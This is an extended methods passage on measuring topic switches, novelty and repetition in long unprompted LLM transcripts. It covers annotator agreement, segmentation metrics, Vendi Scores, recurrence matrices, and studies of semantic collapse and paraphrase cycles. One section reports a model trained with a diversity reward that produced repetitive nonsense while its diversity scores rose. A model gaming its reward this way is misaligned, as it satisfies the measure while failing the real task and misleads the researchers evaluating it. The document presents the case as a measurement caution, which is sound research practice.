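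The labelling model should preferably differ from the model that wrote the transcripts, and its input should leave out the writer's name and settings. Annotators should also check how it handles announced topic switches, because a model may write that it will move on to limpets and then produce another proof about primes.

### Checking the labels against people

At least two people should use the guide to label the same sample of transcripts independently. The sample should include early and late passages from every model and setting in the study, because a method that works well on ordinary prose may fail on emoji or verse.

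Raw agreement is misleading, since most gaps between turns aren't boundaries. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two annotators examine 100 gaps and mark 10 boundaries each, with 6 in common. They also agree that 86 gaps are not boundaries, so p_o is 0.92. By chance they would agree 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 of the time, which makes kappa 0.10/0.18, or 0.56. Agreement of 92% sounds excellent, but the annotators shared only six of the 14 boundaries that either of them marked.

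Agreement between people also gives a standard for judging a program. In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), two people and a language model labelled 100 user prompts. With seven broad topics, kappa was 0.72 between the two people and about 0.61 between the model and either person. With 25 finer topics, kappa was still 0.70 between the people, but fell to 0.55 and 0.57 between the model and each person.

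Labeling accuracy can also vary by subject. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's topic labels with human ones and found an F1 of 0.93 for religion but 0.46 for the loose category of lifestyle, advice and personal development. A run that moves from limpets to vague reflections on presence may therefore become harder to label just as it begins to stay on one topic.

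Kappa and F1 treat a boundary that is one turn off as a complete miss. Beeferman, Berger and Lafferty, in *Text Segmentation Using Exponential Models*, proposed a more forgiving approach, which checks whether pairs of sentences are correctly placed in the same segment or in different ones. Pk is a simpler version of it that slides a window of fixed width along the text. WindowDiff, which Pevzner and Hearst (2002), in *A Critique and Improvement of an Evaluation Metric for Text Segmentation*, introduced to correct some of Pk's faults, counts the boundaries inside the window instead. Recent dialogue studies such as *DASH* (2025) still use both:

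Pk = [1/(N − k)] Σ 1[same_ref(i, i+k) ≠ same_hyp(i, i+k)]

WindowDiff = [1/(N − k)] Σ 1[b_ref(i, i+k) ≠ b_hyp(i, i+k)]

N is the number of turns, and the sum runs from i = 1 to N − k. The subscript "ref" marks the human reference segmentation, and "hyp" marks the program's. "Same" is 1 if turns i and i+k belong to the same segment and 0 otherwise, and b is the number of boundaries between them. The symbol 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The window width k is usually half the average length of the human segments. Both measures are error rates, so 0 is a perfect score.

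Take an invented run of 12 turns, in which each letter is the topic of one turn:

A A B B A C C C C C C C

The human boundaries come after turns 2, 4 and 5. The four segments average three turns, so k is 1.5, which rounds up to 2. Suppose a program finds the boundaries after turns 2 and 5 but misses the one after turn 4. There are ten windows. The program wrongly puts turns 3 and 5 in the same segment, which is one error under both measures. It also finds only one of the two boundaries between turns 4 and 6. This is an error under WindowDiff but not under Pk, because the program still puts turns 4 and 6 in different segments. Pk is therefore 0.1 and WindowDiff is 0.2. Both scores are low even though the program missed a third of the switches and the only return to an earlier topic.

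Pk also penalizes missed boundaries more than false ones. In Pevzner and Hearst's simulations, leaving out half the boundaries gave a Pk of about 0.245, while adding the same number of false ones gave about 0.128. For WindowDiff, the figures were 0.245 and 0.240. A researcher who chose a program by its Pk could therefore pick one that inflates the switch rate.

The kind of text affects scores as much as the measure does. In the *CobSeg* (2026) comparison, one trained program had a Pk of 5.7% on the joined dialogues and 31.1% on TIAGE. A baseline that ignores the text is also useful. Coen placed the correct number of boundaries at equal intervals in each TIAGE dialogue. With errors of one turn allowed, this baseline had an F1 score of 0.633, compared with 0.628 for TextTiling.

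The most direct check on a switch rate is the number of boundaries the program marked divided by the number people marked. A ratio of 1 means the program marked the right number of boundaries, though some may be in the wrong places. Researchers should compute this ratio separately for each model they study. If it is 1.1 for one model and 1.8 for another, the program's errors alone could make the second appear to switch topics far more often. Tuning the cutoff separately for each group of transcripts can create the same problem. When Coen tuned the coherence-scoring method that way, its ratio was 0.64 on the joined dialogues and 3.97 on TIAGE.

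### Switch rates, new topics and returns

Once a run has reliable labels, the switch rate per turn is the number of switches divided by the number of transitions between turns. The 12-turn example has 3 switches in 11 transitions, so its rate is 0.27.

The rate per 1,000 tokens is the number of switches divided by the number of generated tokens, times 1,000. Three switches in 12 turns give a rate of 1 if the turns contain 3,000 tokens and 5 if they contain 600. It is best to report both this rate and the rate per turn, because a long final phase of single-emoji replies adds many turns but hardly any tokens. The rate per turn then falls, while the rate per 1,000 tokens barely changes.

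Two of the switches in the example go to new topics, B and C, and one returns to A. Researchers should count new topics and returns separately, because a run that keeps moving to new topics can have the same switch rate as one that alternates between two old ones. The first switch in any run must go to a new topic, and the number of old topics available for a return grows as the run goes on. Researchers should therefore compare the share of returns over the same number of switches. For each return, they should also note whether the earlier passages on that topic were still in the context window.

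### Dwell time and the unfinished last topic

The dwell times in the example are 2, 2, 1 and at least 7 turns. The last one is only a minimum because the record ends before topic C does. Statisticians call such an observation censored.

The average dwell time is 1.7 turns when leaving out the last segment and 3 turns when treating it as complete. Both averages are likely too low, and the first is worse because long topics are the most likely to be unfinished when a transcript ends.

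The usual methods for censored data assume that the stopping point is unrelated to what the model was about to do. This holds when a run stops at a fixed number of turns, but not when a researcher stops it because it has become dull. If the model chooses to end the run, the final segment is neither censored nor ended by a topic switch.

### Switch hazard

The switch hazard uses the unfinished segment without guessing its full length. For each number of turns d, it is the number of segments that ended after exactly d turns, divided by the number that lasted at least d turns and have a recorded turn after their d-th.

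| Turns on the topic so far | Segments that could switch next | Switches | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 3 to 6 | 1 at each length, 4 chances in all | 0 | 0/4 |

All four segments lasted at least one turn, and the second visit to A ended there. The first visit to A and the visit to B each ended after two turns. C had four more chances to end, after three, four, five and six turns, but continued each time. The record ends after C's seventh turn, so C drops out of the calculation at that point. In total there are 11 chances to end and 3 switches, the same totals as in the switch rate.

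Multiplying the chances of staying gives the estimated share of topics that last longer than d turns:

S(d) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(d)),

where h is the hazard. For the example, S is 3/4 after one turn and 1/4 after two, and then stays at 1/4. The median dwell time is two turns, but the mean can't be estimated without further assumptions, because the record doesn't show how long the remaining quarter would last.

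The average rate of 0.27 hides how the run settled. There were three switches in the first five transitions, a rate of 0.6, and none in the last six. Compare this run:

A A A B B B A A A C C C

The second run also has 3 switches in 11 transitions, with two new topics and one return, but it changes subject at regular intervals. No summary based only on those counts can distinguish the two runs.

Still, the first run isn't strong evidence that the model settled. If every transition had a 3/11 chance of being a switch, six transitions in a row would include no switches about 15% of the time. Researchers need to pool the hazard over many runs and estimate its uncertainty by resampling whole runs, not single turns.

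Researchers should also plot the switch rate by position in the run. In the example, the long stay on C takes up the end of the run. This pattern would appear if the model stops switching after turn 5 on any topic, or if it happened to reach one absorbing topic. With many runs, researchers can compare switch rates between topics that have lasted the same number of turns but began early or late in the run.

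The hazard in pooled data can fall even if a model doesn't become less likely to leave a topic the longer it stays. Suppose half of all topics have a 50% chance of ending at every turn and the other half have a 10% chance. The pooled hazard is 30% at the first turn, 24% at the second and 19% at the third, although no topic's own chance of ending has changed. It falls because the topics with the higher chance tend to end sooner and so make up less of what remains. Pooling different kinds of topic could also hide a rising hazard, which is the pattern to expect if a model leaves each topic as it runs out of new material.

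## Scoring novelty and semantic diversity

A switch rate measures how often a run changes subject, but not how much new material it produces between changes. A model that writes something new about tides in each of fifty turns has a switch rate of zero, and so does one that repeats the same three sentences about tides fifty times. Researchers distinguish these runs by measuring how much each passage differs from other passages in the run.

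### New compared with what?

A passage can be new compared with the start of the run, with the passage just before it, or with everything so far. If e(t) is the embedding of passage t, the corresponding cosine distances are:

- Distance from the opening: 1 − cos(e(t), e(1))
- Distance from the previous passage: 1 − cos(e(t), e(t−1))
- Distance from the nearest earlier passage: the smallest value of 1 − cos(e(t), e(s)) for any s < t

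In a hypothetical run that opens with a passage about tides, unrelated subjects are at distance 1 and the repeats are word for word.

| Passage | From the opening | From the previous passage | From the nearest earlier passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Tax law | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Tides, repeated | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Tax law, repeated | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5. Bees | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Passage 4 contains nothing new, but it is far from both the opening and the previous passage. Only its distance from the nearest earlier passage shows that it repeats earlier material. A loop that alternates between two texts would score 1 on distance from the previous passage for as long as it lasted.

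Some studies compare each passage with the average of all earlier embeddings, which makes repeats look partly new. After passages 1 and 2, on tides and tax law, the average is at 45 degrees to each embedding, so an exact repeat of the tides passage would score 1 − cos 45°, or 0.29.

Distance from the nearest earlier passage tends to fall as a run gets longer, because later passages have more earlier ones to resemble. Researchers can avoid this bias by comparing every passage with the same number of randomly drawn earlier passages, but they will then miss some repeats. They can reasonably use the full history to find repeats and the random draws to plot a trend.

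The choice of comparison also matters in real data. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss research topics and write proposals. In some groups a leader assigned directions to the others, while in others agents playing PhD students spoke as equals. Turns in the leader-led groups stayed closer to the opening contribution, with a mean distance of 0.37 versus 0.56 in the student groups. But when Chen and colleagues compared each turn with the average of all earlier turns, the two kinds of group scored almost the same, 0.295 and 0.306.

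Both results hold because the leader-led agents stayed close to the leader's plan while adding about as much to the discussion per turn as the other agents. The type of opening may partly explain the gap in distance from the opening, since one was a plan for the discussion and the other was a student's first contribution.

### How varied a set of passages is

Researchers can also score the variety of a whole set of passages. The simplest measure is the mean pairwise distance. For n passages it is

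MPD = [2 / (n(n − 1))] Σ [1 − cos(e(i), e(j))],

where the sum runs over every pair with i < j.

The Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng proposed in 2022, estimates the effective number of distinct passages in the set. It takes four steps:

1. Put the cosine similarity between every two passages into an n × n table.
2. Divide every entry by n.
3. Find the table's eigenvalues, λ(1) to λ(n). Each is the share of the set that lies along one independent direction of meaning, and together they add up to 1.
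4. Compute VS = exp(−Σ λ(i) log λ(i)), counting 0 log 0 as 0.

Suppose two passages are identical and a third is unrelated to them. After step 2 the table is

| | Tides | Tides, repeated | Tax law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tides | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Tides, repeated | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Tax law | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

The two tides passages share one direction, so the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The score is exp(0.637), or about 1.89. It is slightly below 2 because two passages are about tides and only one is about tax law. Three identical passages would score 1, and three unrelated ones would score 3. The mean pairwise distance is (0 + 1 + 1)/3, or 0.67.

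The two measures can rank sets differently. Suppose one run of four passages has two identical passages about tides and two identical passages about tax law. Its mean pairwise distance is 0.67 and its Vendi Score is 2. Another run has four different passages about the sea, and every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.4. Its mean pairwise distance is lower, at 0.60, but its Vendi Score is higher, at 3.26. The first run has the higher mean distance because its two subjects are far apart, but the lower Vendi Score because it repeats itself on both. For a study of boredom, the Vendi Score is usually more useful because repetition lowers it more.

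Chen and colleagues compared both measures with human judgement by having five PhD students in AI choose the more diverse of two proposal sets. The Vendi Score matched the majority's choice in 87% of comparisons and mean pairwise distance in 81%. The proposals followed a fixed format, so agreement may be lower on transcripts that drift into verse or emoji.

Neither measure depends on the order of the passages. A run that covers tides and then tax law scores the same as one that alternates between them at every turn, so these scores can't replace a switch rate.

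### Whether new material lasts

When a model introduces a new subject, it may stay with it or drop it at once. In *Individuals, institutions, and innovation in the debates of the French Revolution*, Barron and colleagues (2018) devised a way to measure this in parliamentary speeches by comparing each speech with those shortly before and after it.

For a window of w passages on each side, the scores are

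Novelty: N(t) = (1/w) Σ D(t, t − d)

Transience: T(t) = (1/w) Σ D(t, t + d)

Resonance: R(t) = N(t) − T(t)

where d runs from 1 to w and D is the difference between two passages. Barron and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the passages' mixtures of topics, but researchers can substitute cosine distance.

Suppose a run has three passages about tides followed by three about bees, and w is 2. The first passage about bees differs completely from the two before it and not at all from the two after it, so its novelty is 1, its transience is 0 and its resonance is 1. If the run instead returns to tides after only one passage about bees, that passage has a novelty of 1 and a transience of 1, so its resonance is 0.

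The passage where the run returns to tides has a novelty of 0.5, because one of the two passages before it is about bees. Its resonance is also 0.5, even though the run has only resumed an old subject. A wider window would reduce this effect but also blur short topics. A better solution is to compute resonance only for passages that are also far from everything earlier in the run.

In a parliament, high resonance meant that other speakers had taken up a speech's themes, but in a transcript from one model, a new sentence can persist because the model is copying its own context. The first sentence of a loop would have high novelty and no transience, so it would get the highest possible resonance even though the run produced nothing new after it. Researchers need to check whether the passages that follow add new material or repeat the first one.

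Resonance is also undefined for the last w passages of a run, because fewer than w passages follow each of them. An analysis should leave those passages out, since treating the missing text as unchanged would make the final topic look more lasting than there is evidence for.

### A thousand rounds with no topic

*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai et al., 2026) applied several of these measures to long conversations with no set topic. In each conversation, three copies of one model received a prompt saying they existed in "an infinite space with no constraints or rules" and could take any action. They spoke in random order. A separate model sorted the messages and passed along those meant for others. Each copy's input included the recent conversation and relevant older messages from a database.

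The study covered Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 5 and two OpenAI models, GPT-4-mini and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model produced three runs of 1,000 rounds. Kong and colleagues divided every run into 100 intervals of 10 rounds and computed one embedding for the text of each interval.

The models kept using new words. By round 500, a run had used 3,572 different words on average. Vocabulary grows in any long text, so Kong and colleagues calculated how many different words would appear if someone drew words at random with the same frequencies, and got 3,382. In the last 200 rounds, the models introduced 0.70 new words per 100 words, about twice the 0.35 expected from random draws.

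The meaning of the text changed much less. Over the last 500 rounds, the mean cosine distance from the first 10 rounds was 0.192 (95% confidence interval 0.165 to 0.220). The distance had stopped growing by then, with an estimated slope of 0.001 per 100 rounds, indistinguishable from zero. When a single copy continued from its own output, the distance similarly rose early and then grew more slowly, so the pattern doesn't require conversation.

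Kong and colleagues call this "semantic collapse", but the evidence for a loss of variety is uneven. They compared the Vendi Scores of the first and last thirds of each run, using random draws of ten blocks of 16 tokens. The score divided by the number of blocks fell from 0.716 to 0.696, a change of −0.020 (95% confidence interval −0.038 to −0.003). Ten blocks therefore contained the equivalent of 7.2 distinct blocks in the first third and 7.0 in the last. Sixteen tokens make about a dozen words, so this score also reflects the variety of phrases more than of subjects.

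A topic model gave clearer evidence of narrowing. Kong and colleagues estimated the mixture of topics in each interval and converted it to an effective number of topics, which is 1 when a single topic accounts for the whole interval. This number fell from 2.38 in the first 100 rounds to 1.65 in the last 100. They refitted the model with six numbers of topics and ten random starts for each, and found narrowing in all 60 versions.

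They also checked whether embedding distance reflected differences in meaning. They sampled 200 pairs of intervals, 40 from each fifth of the range of distances. Two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rated each pair's similarity from 1 to 5 without seeing the distances. Pairs with greater distances were rated less similar, with rank correlations of −0.86 for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.72 for Claude Opus 5.

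These correlations are strong, but the raters were models and may make some of the same errors as the embeddings. The sample also mixed intervals from different models and runs. Intervals from different models may be easy to tell apart, whereas the main result depends on comparing early and late text from the same run, so a check limited to pairs from the same run would be more relevant.

### When nonsense counts as diversity

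Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of intervention to keep the text varied. One was raising the temperature, which at the highest setting added vocabulary but reduced semantic diversity. The most instructive intervention for measurement was reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs more than others. They trained Qwen-7B, a small open model, while it conversed, and rewarded messages that were far from recent messages, the start of the run, and the other agents' messages.

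The scores improved even though the transcripts had degenerated into repetitive nonsense. Diversity between runs, the mean pairwise distance between different runs at the same point in time, rose by 0.259 compared with the untrained model, because each run repeated different nonsense. One run repeated variants of "next step" in English and Chinese, mixed with fragments of code, while another repeated scraps about mathematics.

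Vocabulary stopped growing early in these runs, a sign of a problem that the embedding distances did not reveal. Kong and colleagues recognised the problem and don't count the condition as a success. A researcher with only the diversity scores could easily have concluded that the training had removed the model's tendency to settle.

The result within runs depended on which interval the distance was measured from. Training raised the distance by 0.403 when measured from the first interval, a clear effect, but by only 0.094 when measured from the second, which was not statistically significant. Most of the movement happened at the very beginning, before the runs settled into their own patterns. Kong and colleagues report in their main text that no intervention reliably increased diversity within runs, but for this condition that is true only when measuring from the second interval.

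The opening is a poor reference point when it is unusual. The first few rounds of an ordinary run may consist of greetings and introductions, and any later subject will look far from them. Repeating the analysis from a later starting point is an easy way to check whether this matters.

### What a distance of 0.192 can hide

A flat curve of distance from the opening suggests that a run is staying put but doesn't prove it, because two intervals can be equally far from the opening and still far from each other. A cosine distance of 0.192 is an angle of about 36 degrees. Two late intervals could lie 36 degrees from the opening on opposite sides, which would put them 72 degrees apart, at a cosine distance of 0.69. A run that kept jumping between them would stay at a distance of 0.192 from the opening.

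A low distance is ambiguous too. A run that never leaves tides and a run that goes from tides to tax law and bees and back both score near 0 at the end. A single late value can't distinguish them, though the whole curve could if the excursion lasted long enough.

Distance from the previous interval helps separate these cases. Kong and colleagues found that the mean difference between the topic mixtures of neighbouring intervals fell from 0.165 to 0.103, so large jumps probably became less common. But not all runs settled. When they sorted each model's intervals into clusters, some runs moved between clusters at various points, while others stayed in one throughout.

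The clusters' centres were 0.162 apart on average, nearly as far as the late text was from the opening. Phi-4 had two clusters, one mostly about clarifying tasks and the other about feedback, learning and putting plans into practice. A move between them might well count as a topic switch under a detailed coding guide, even though the run would look settled on a graph of distance from the opening.

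Long intervals hide even more topic switches. Kong and colleagues' 15 runs contained 103,844 messages, or about 69 per interval. If every interval had five rounds about tides followed by five about tax law, the run would change subject twice every ten rounds. But the intervals' embeddings would be nearly identical, so the distance between neighbouring intervals would be close to zero.

Averaging also makes distances smaller. Suppose every two passages in a run have a cosine similarity of c, whether or not they come from the same interval. If a researcher averages the embeddings of m passages in each interval, the distance between two intervals is

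(1 − c) / (1 + (m − 1)c).

With c = 0.5, the distance is 0.5 for single passages, 0.09 for averages of ten and 0.014 for averages of 70. The passages themselves are equally varied in all three cases.

This formula doesn't apply exactly to Kong and colleagues' figures, because they embedded long stretches of text instead of averaging the embeddings of individual messages, but their results show the same kind of gap. Two messages about the same topic were 0.412 apart on average, more than twice the distance of 0.192 between the late intervals and the opening. Two messages about different topics were 0.677 apart. The small distance between intervals is therefore not evidence that individual messages had become near-copies of the early ones.

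The study gives good evidence that the overall mix of subjects stayed close to where it began and narrowed. It doesn't show how often the models changed subject within that mix. A model could produce similar curves by cycling through a few favourite subjects and leaving each one as soon as it had nothing to add.

### When measures disagree

Researchers sometimes treat distance in meaning as one quantity that any reasonable method will recover. The design-meeting comparison by Khan and colleagues is a counterexample. Each method below measures how far the project managers' remarks and Llama's replies were from the preceding turns:

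| Method | What it compares | Which remarks were farther? | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence embeddings | Learned representations of meaning | Human | 0.644 |
| TF-IDF | Word counts, with rare words weighted more | No difference | 0.002 |
| Topic model | Estimated mixtures of 15 topics | Llama | 0.703 |

The two large effects point in opposite directions. This disagreement persisted in the 73 pairs with more similar lengths, where the effect sizes were 0.514 for embeddings and 0.712 for the topic model. Length was a plausible explanation because Llama's replies averaged 38.5 words and the managers' remarks 23.5. The disagreement also persisted when Khan and colleagues removed duplicated contexts.

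Style may be part of the reason. Llama's written advice could use words that people rarely say in meetings, which would put it in different topics even when it responded closely to what people had said. A manager's remark could use ordinary meeting vocabulary to raise something from an hour earlier. Khan and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it would be easy to check by having people rate a sample of the remarks.

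Measures can also disagree because they describe different things. In the same study, Chen and colleagues tracked groups' ideas over rounds of debate. The centre of the ideas moved more slowly with each round, while the mean pairwise distance between ideas rose. The groups were settling on a general direction and exploring more widely around it.

An unstructured transcript could likewise settle on the sea as its general subject and then range from limpets to shipwrecks to tidal power. Judged by speed alone, the run would seem to be getting stuck, whereas judged by spread it would seem to be opening up. A fall in both measures is better evidence that a run is narrowing.

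### Passage length, sample size and embedding model

Passage length affects every distance in this section. Embeddings of short passages vary a lot because a few words can determine them, while embeddings of long passages blend several subjects. When Kong and colleagues compared models' messages with people's, adjusting for message length removed between 24% and 36% of the difference. If a model's replies become shorter over a run, the effect of length could be mistaken for a change in novelty. Dividing all text into passages of equal length avoids most of this problem, though it will split some sentences and join some replies.

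The Vendi Score also depends on the number of passages. Suppose every two passages have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Ten such passages have a Vendi Score of 5.3, while twenty have a score of 8.1. Dividing by the number of passages doesn't correct for this, because the result falls from 0.53 to 0.40. The mean pairwise distance stays at 0.5. To compare the Vendi Scores of two runs, researchers should draw the same number of passages from each, repeat the draw many times and average the results, as Kong and colleagues did with their blocks.

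For the same reason, Vendi Scores from different studies are rarely comparable. In Kong and colleagues' topic-free runs, the score divided by the number of blocks was about 0.7. In a separate set of runs, with a discussion topic and twenty passages of 100 tokens, the models averaged 0.25. The topic may explain some of the gap, but the different numbers and lengths of passages would produce one anyway.

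The number of runs matters most for measures of diversity between runs. With three runs there are only three pairs to compare, and each run appears in two of them. Kong and colleagues produced six shorter runs per model to see how much more precise the estimates became. The average standard error fell from 0.066 with three runs to 0.033 with six. With three runs, a difference of 0.1 between two models could easily be due to chance.

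Different embedding models give different values for the same text. Chen and colleagues computed Vendi Scores with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and again with BGE-large, an open model. The BGE scores were 22% to 32% lower. Most of the rankings stayed the same, but one pair changed places. With the OpenAI model, groups that mixed senior and junior roles scored 6.08 and groups without roles scored 5.57. With BGE, the scores were 4.13 and 4.14. Groups without roles had the higher mean pairwise distance even with the OpenAI model, at 0.285 compared with 0.272.

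Chen and colleagues describe the rankings as identical across embedding models and measures, but their figures show small differences. These differences don't change their main finding about the most and least diverse groups. Still, a small difference that appears with only one embedding model is weak evidence that one model's transcripts are more novel than another's.

### A small set to report

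Four scores cover most of what a study of topic switching needs:

| Score | What it detects | How to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the nearest earlier passage | Repeats, including returns to much older text | Passages of 200 tokens; add a version with equal numbers of earlier passages for trends |
| Distance from the previous passage | The size of each step | The same passages |
| Vendi Score | The variety within each stretch of the run | Equal numbers of passages from every stretch |
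| Distance from the opening | Movement away from the starting subject | Two different starting points |

Studies of attractor states should also report the mean pairwise distance between runs. For each score, they should give the passage length, the number of passages, the embedding model, and results from a second embedding model. As with switch rates, it is safest to compute one value per run before comparing models.

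Researchers should also read some of the highest- and lowest-scoring passages. This would have exposed the nonsense in the reinforcement-learning runs within minutes. Counting new words is another useful check, as long as the texts compared are the same length.

The most relevant evidence for boredom comes from combining novelty scores with topic labels. If a model leaves topics because they have stopped yielding anything new, its passages on a topic should become more similar to its earlier passages on that topic before it switches. Averages over whole runs can't show this order, so researchers need to align the passages before each switch and compare them with passages equally far into topics the model did not leave.

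The topic labels for that analysis shouldn't come from the same embeddings as the novelty scores. A program that marks a boundary wherever the cosine distance jumps will always find high novelty there and will tend to find low novelty just before it. The expected pattern would then appear even in a run that changed subject at random. Labels from people, or from a language model that follows a coding guide, avoid this circularity.

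## Tracking self-similarity and entropy over time

The scores in the previous section compare each passage with one reference point, such as the opening or the nearest earlier passage. A self-similarity matrix keeps every comparison. For a run of N passages it is an N × N table, and the entry in row i and column j is the cosine similarity between passages i and j:

S(i, j) = cos(e(i), e(j)).

The diagonal contains only 1s, because each passage is identical to itself. The halves on either side of it are mirror images.

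### Reading the matrix

With topic labels, researchers can fill in the table with matches instead of similarities. Here is the 12-turn example run, with # wherever two turns share a topic:

```
    A A B B A C C C C C C C
A   # # . . # . . . . . . .
A   # # . . # . . . . . . .
B   . . # # . . . . . . . .
B   . . # # . . . . . . . .
A   # # . . # . . . . . . .
C   . . . . . # # # # # # #
C   . . . . . # # # # # # #
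C   . . . . . # # # # # # #
C   . . . . . # # # # # # #
C   . . . . . # # # # # # #
C   . . . . . # # # # # # #
C   . . . . . # # # # # # #
```

Each square block on the diagonal is a topic segment, and its width is the dwell time. The two off-diagonal marks at the left of the fifth row show the return to topic A. The large block at the lower right is the long stay on topic C.

Embeddings produce shades instead of two values, which reveals more patterns. A loop appears as stripes parallel to the diagonal, and the distance from the diagonal to the first stripe is the length of the loop. Drift appears as a bright diagonal that fades evenly on both sides, with no block edges. If each passage's embedding is rotated 15 degrees from the previous one, always in the same direction, neighbouring passages have a cosine similarity of 0.97, but passages three steps apart have 0.71 and passages six steps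 apart have 0. Comparing only neighbours would miss this drift.

Stripes in a self-similarity plot can come from a regular format as well as from a model stuck in a loop. *Chaos in reason* (2026) plots similarities between a model's hidden states, the numbers inside the network as it writes. The periodic patterns came from strongly regular formats, such as numbered suggestions. A list of ten seabirds, each with a habitat and a diet, could produce the same stripes even though every entry is new. Researchers therefore need to read the corresponding text before concluding that the model is looping.

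The matrix can also show a loop before the wording repeats. In an example from *Circular Reasoning* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model working on a problem kept returning to the same clusters of meaning well before it repeated any text.

### Recurrence rate

A recurrence matrix turns the shades back into yes or no. *Detecting event-related recurrences by symbolic analysis* (2014) gives the standard definition, in which R(i, j) is 1 if the states at times i and j lie within a set distance ε of each other, and 0 otherwise. For text, the states can also be words or other codes that either match or don't, as in *Dynamic Natural Language Processing with Recurrence Quantification Analysis* (2018). The recurrence rate is the share of pairs that match:

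RR = [2 / (N(N − 1))] Σ R(i, j), summed over every pair with i < j.

The 12-turn example has 66 pairs of turns. Three pairs share topic A, one shares B and 21 share C, so the rate is 25/66, or 0.38. The earlier comparison run, A A A B B B A A A C C C, has a rate of 0.32, although both runs contain three switches.

The recurrence rate depends on ε. *Chaos in reason* fixes the rate at 0.03, so 3% of pairs count as matches in every plot. This makes the shapes of different plots easier to compare, but the rate then can't show which run repeats itself more. To compare rates, researchers should choose ε from pilot transcripts and keep it the same for every run.

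### Cycles that the previous turn doesn't reveal

Suppose a run alternates between two unrelated texts, X and Y:

| | X | Y | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Distance from the previous turn is 1 throughout, as in the earlier example of an alternating loop. Similarity at a fixed lag k reveals the repetition:

s(k) = [1 / (N − k)] Σ cos(e(i), e(i + k)), for i from 1 to N − k.

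Here s(1) is 0, s(2) is 1 and s(3) is 0. A loop of length L produces peaks at lags L, 2L, 3L and so on, while a run that stays on one subject has fairly high similarity at every lag. In a conversation between two speakers with different roles, similarity is normally somewhat higher at even lags, because those lags compare each speaker with itself.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, found two-step cycles in practice. They gave models a human-written sentence to paraphrase, then had them paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. They measured the difference d between two versions as a normalised edit distance, which counts the character changes needed to turn one into the other. Their periodicity score is

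τ = 1 − [1 / (M − 2)] Σ d(T(i), T(i − 2)), for i from 3 to M,

where T(i) is the version after round i and M is the number of rounds. The score was 0.60 for Llama3-70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. When Wang and colleagues plotted the difference between every two versions, light and dark cells alternated like a chessboard.

τ alone doesn't prove that a cycle has two steps, because a model that returned the same sentence every time would also score 1. Comparing each paraphrase with its immediate source (lag 1) rules that out. With a prompt that required more grammatical variety, versions two steps apart differed by 0.33 on average, while a paraphrase differed from its source by 0.68.

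The task encourages alternation. Each paraphrase has to differ from the sentence the model is given, and the version from two rounds earlier already meets that requirement. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous version and required something different from both, the cycle grew to three steps. Their main procedure also strengthened the effect by generating ten candidates per round and continuing with the most probable one. Choosing a candidate at random reduced the periodicity. In an unstructured transcript, nobody asks the model to restate its last message, and older messages usually remain in the context window. The study is a good reason to check several lags, but it doesn't show how often free-running models fall into two-step cycles.

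### The Strix tests

Kellogg's blog also carries a set of tests that depend on comparison with the previous output. Their author is an AI agent that Kellogg built on Claude Opus 4.5: Strix, in *What Happens When You Leave an AI Alone?* (December 2025). In the first test, GPT-4o-mini received a prompt to follow its curiosity and then ran for 30 iterations with no new input. It kept proposing things it could explore without starting on any of them. Later tests gave other models a persona and recorded the TF-IDF similarity between consecutive outputs, where 1 means the same words in the same proportions:

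| Model | Architecture | Total parameters | Similarity to previous output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Dense | 3 billion | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | Dense | 32 billion | 0.89 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | Mixture of experts | 30 billion | 0.257 |
| Qwen3-235B | Mixture of experts | 235 billion | About 0.25 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Mixture of experts | 80 billion | 0.24 |

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model routes each token to a few of its subnetworks. Strix concludes that routing rather than total size keeps a model from collapsing into repetition.

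Five models can't support that conclusion. If architecture had no effect, the two dense models would still have the two highest scores one time in ten. Running each model more often wouldn't help, because the claim is about kinds of model and there would still be only five models.

The dense and mixture-of-experts models also differ in other ways that affect repetition. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested the same DeepSeek model on competition mathematics and counted a response as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, the 32-billion-parameter model looped in 37% of responses and the 1.5-billion-parameter version in 76%. QwQ-32B, which is also dense and about the same size as the larger DeepSeek model, looped in 4%.

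Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the difference to distillation, which trains a smaller "student" model on a larger one's outputs. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a student of QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of responses. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would have looped as rarely as its teacher. The dense 32-billion-parameter model that Strix used as a control was also distilled, so its score of 0.89 could reflect how DeepSeek trained it. The looping results come from mathematics problems rather than free-running transcripts, but they show that two dense models of the same size can differ greatly.

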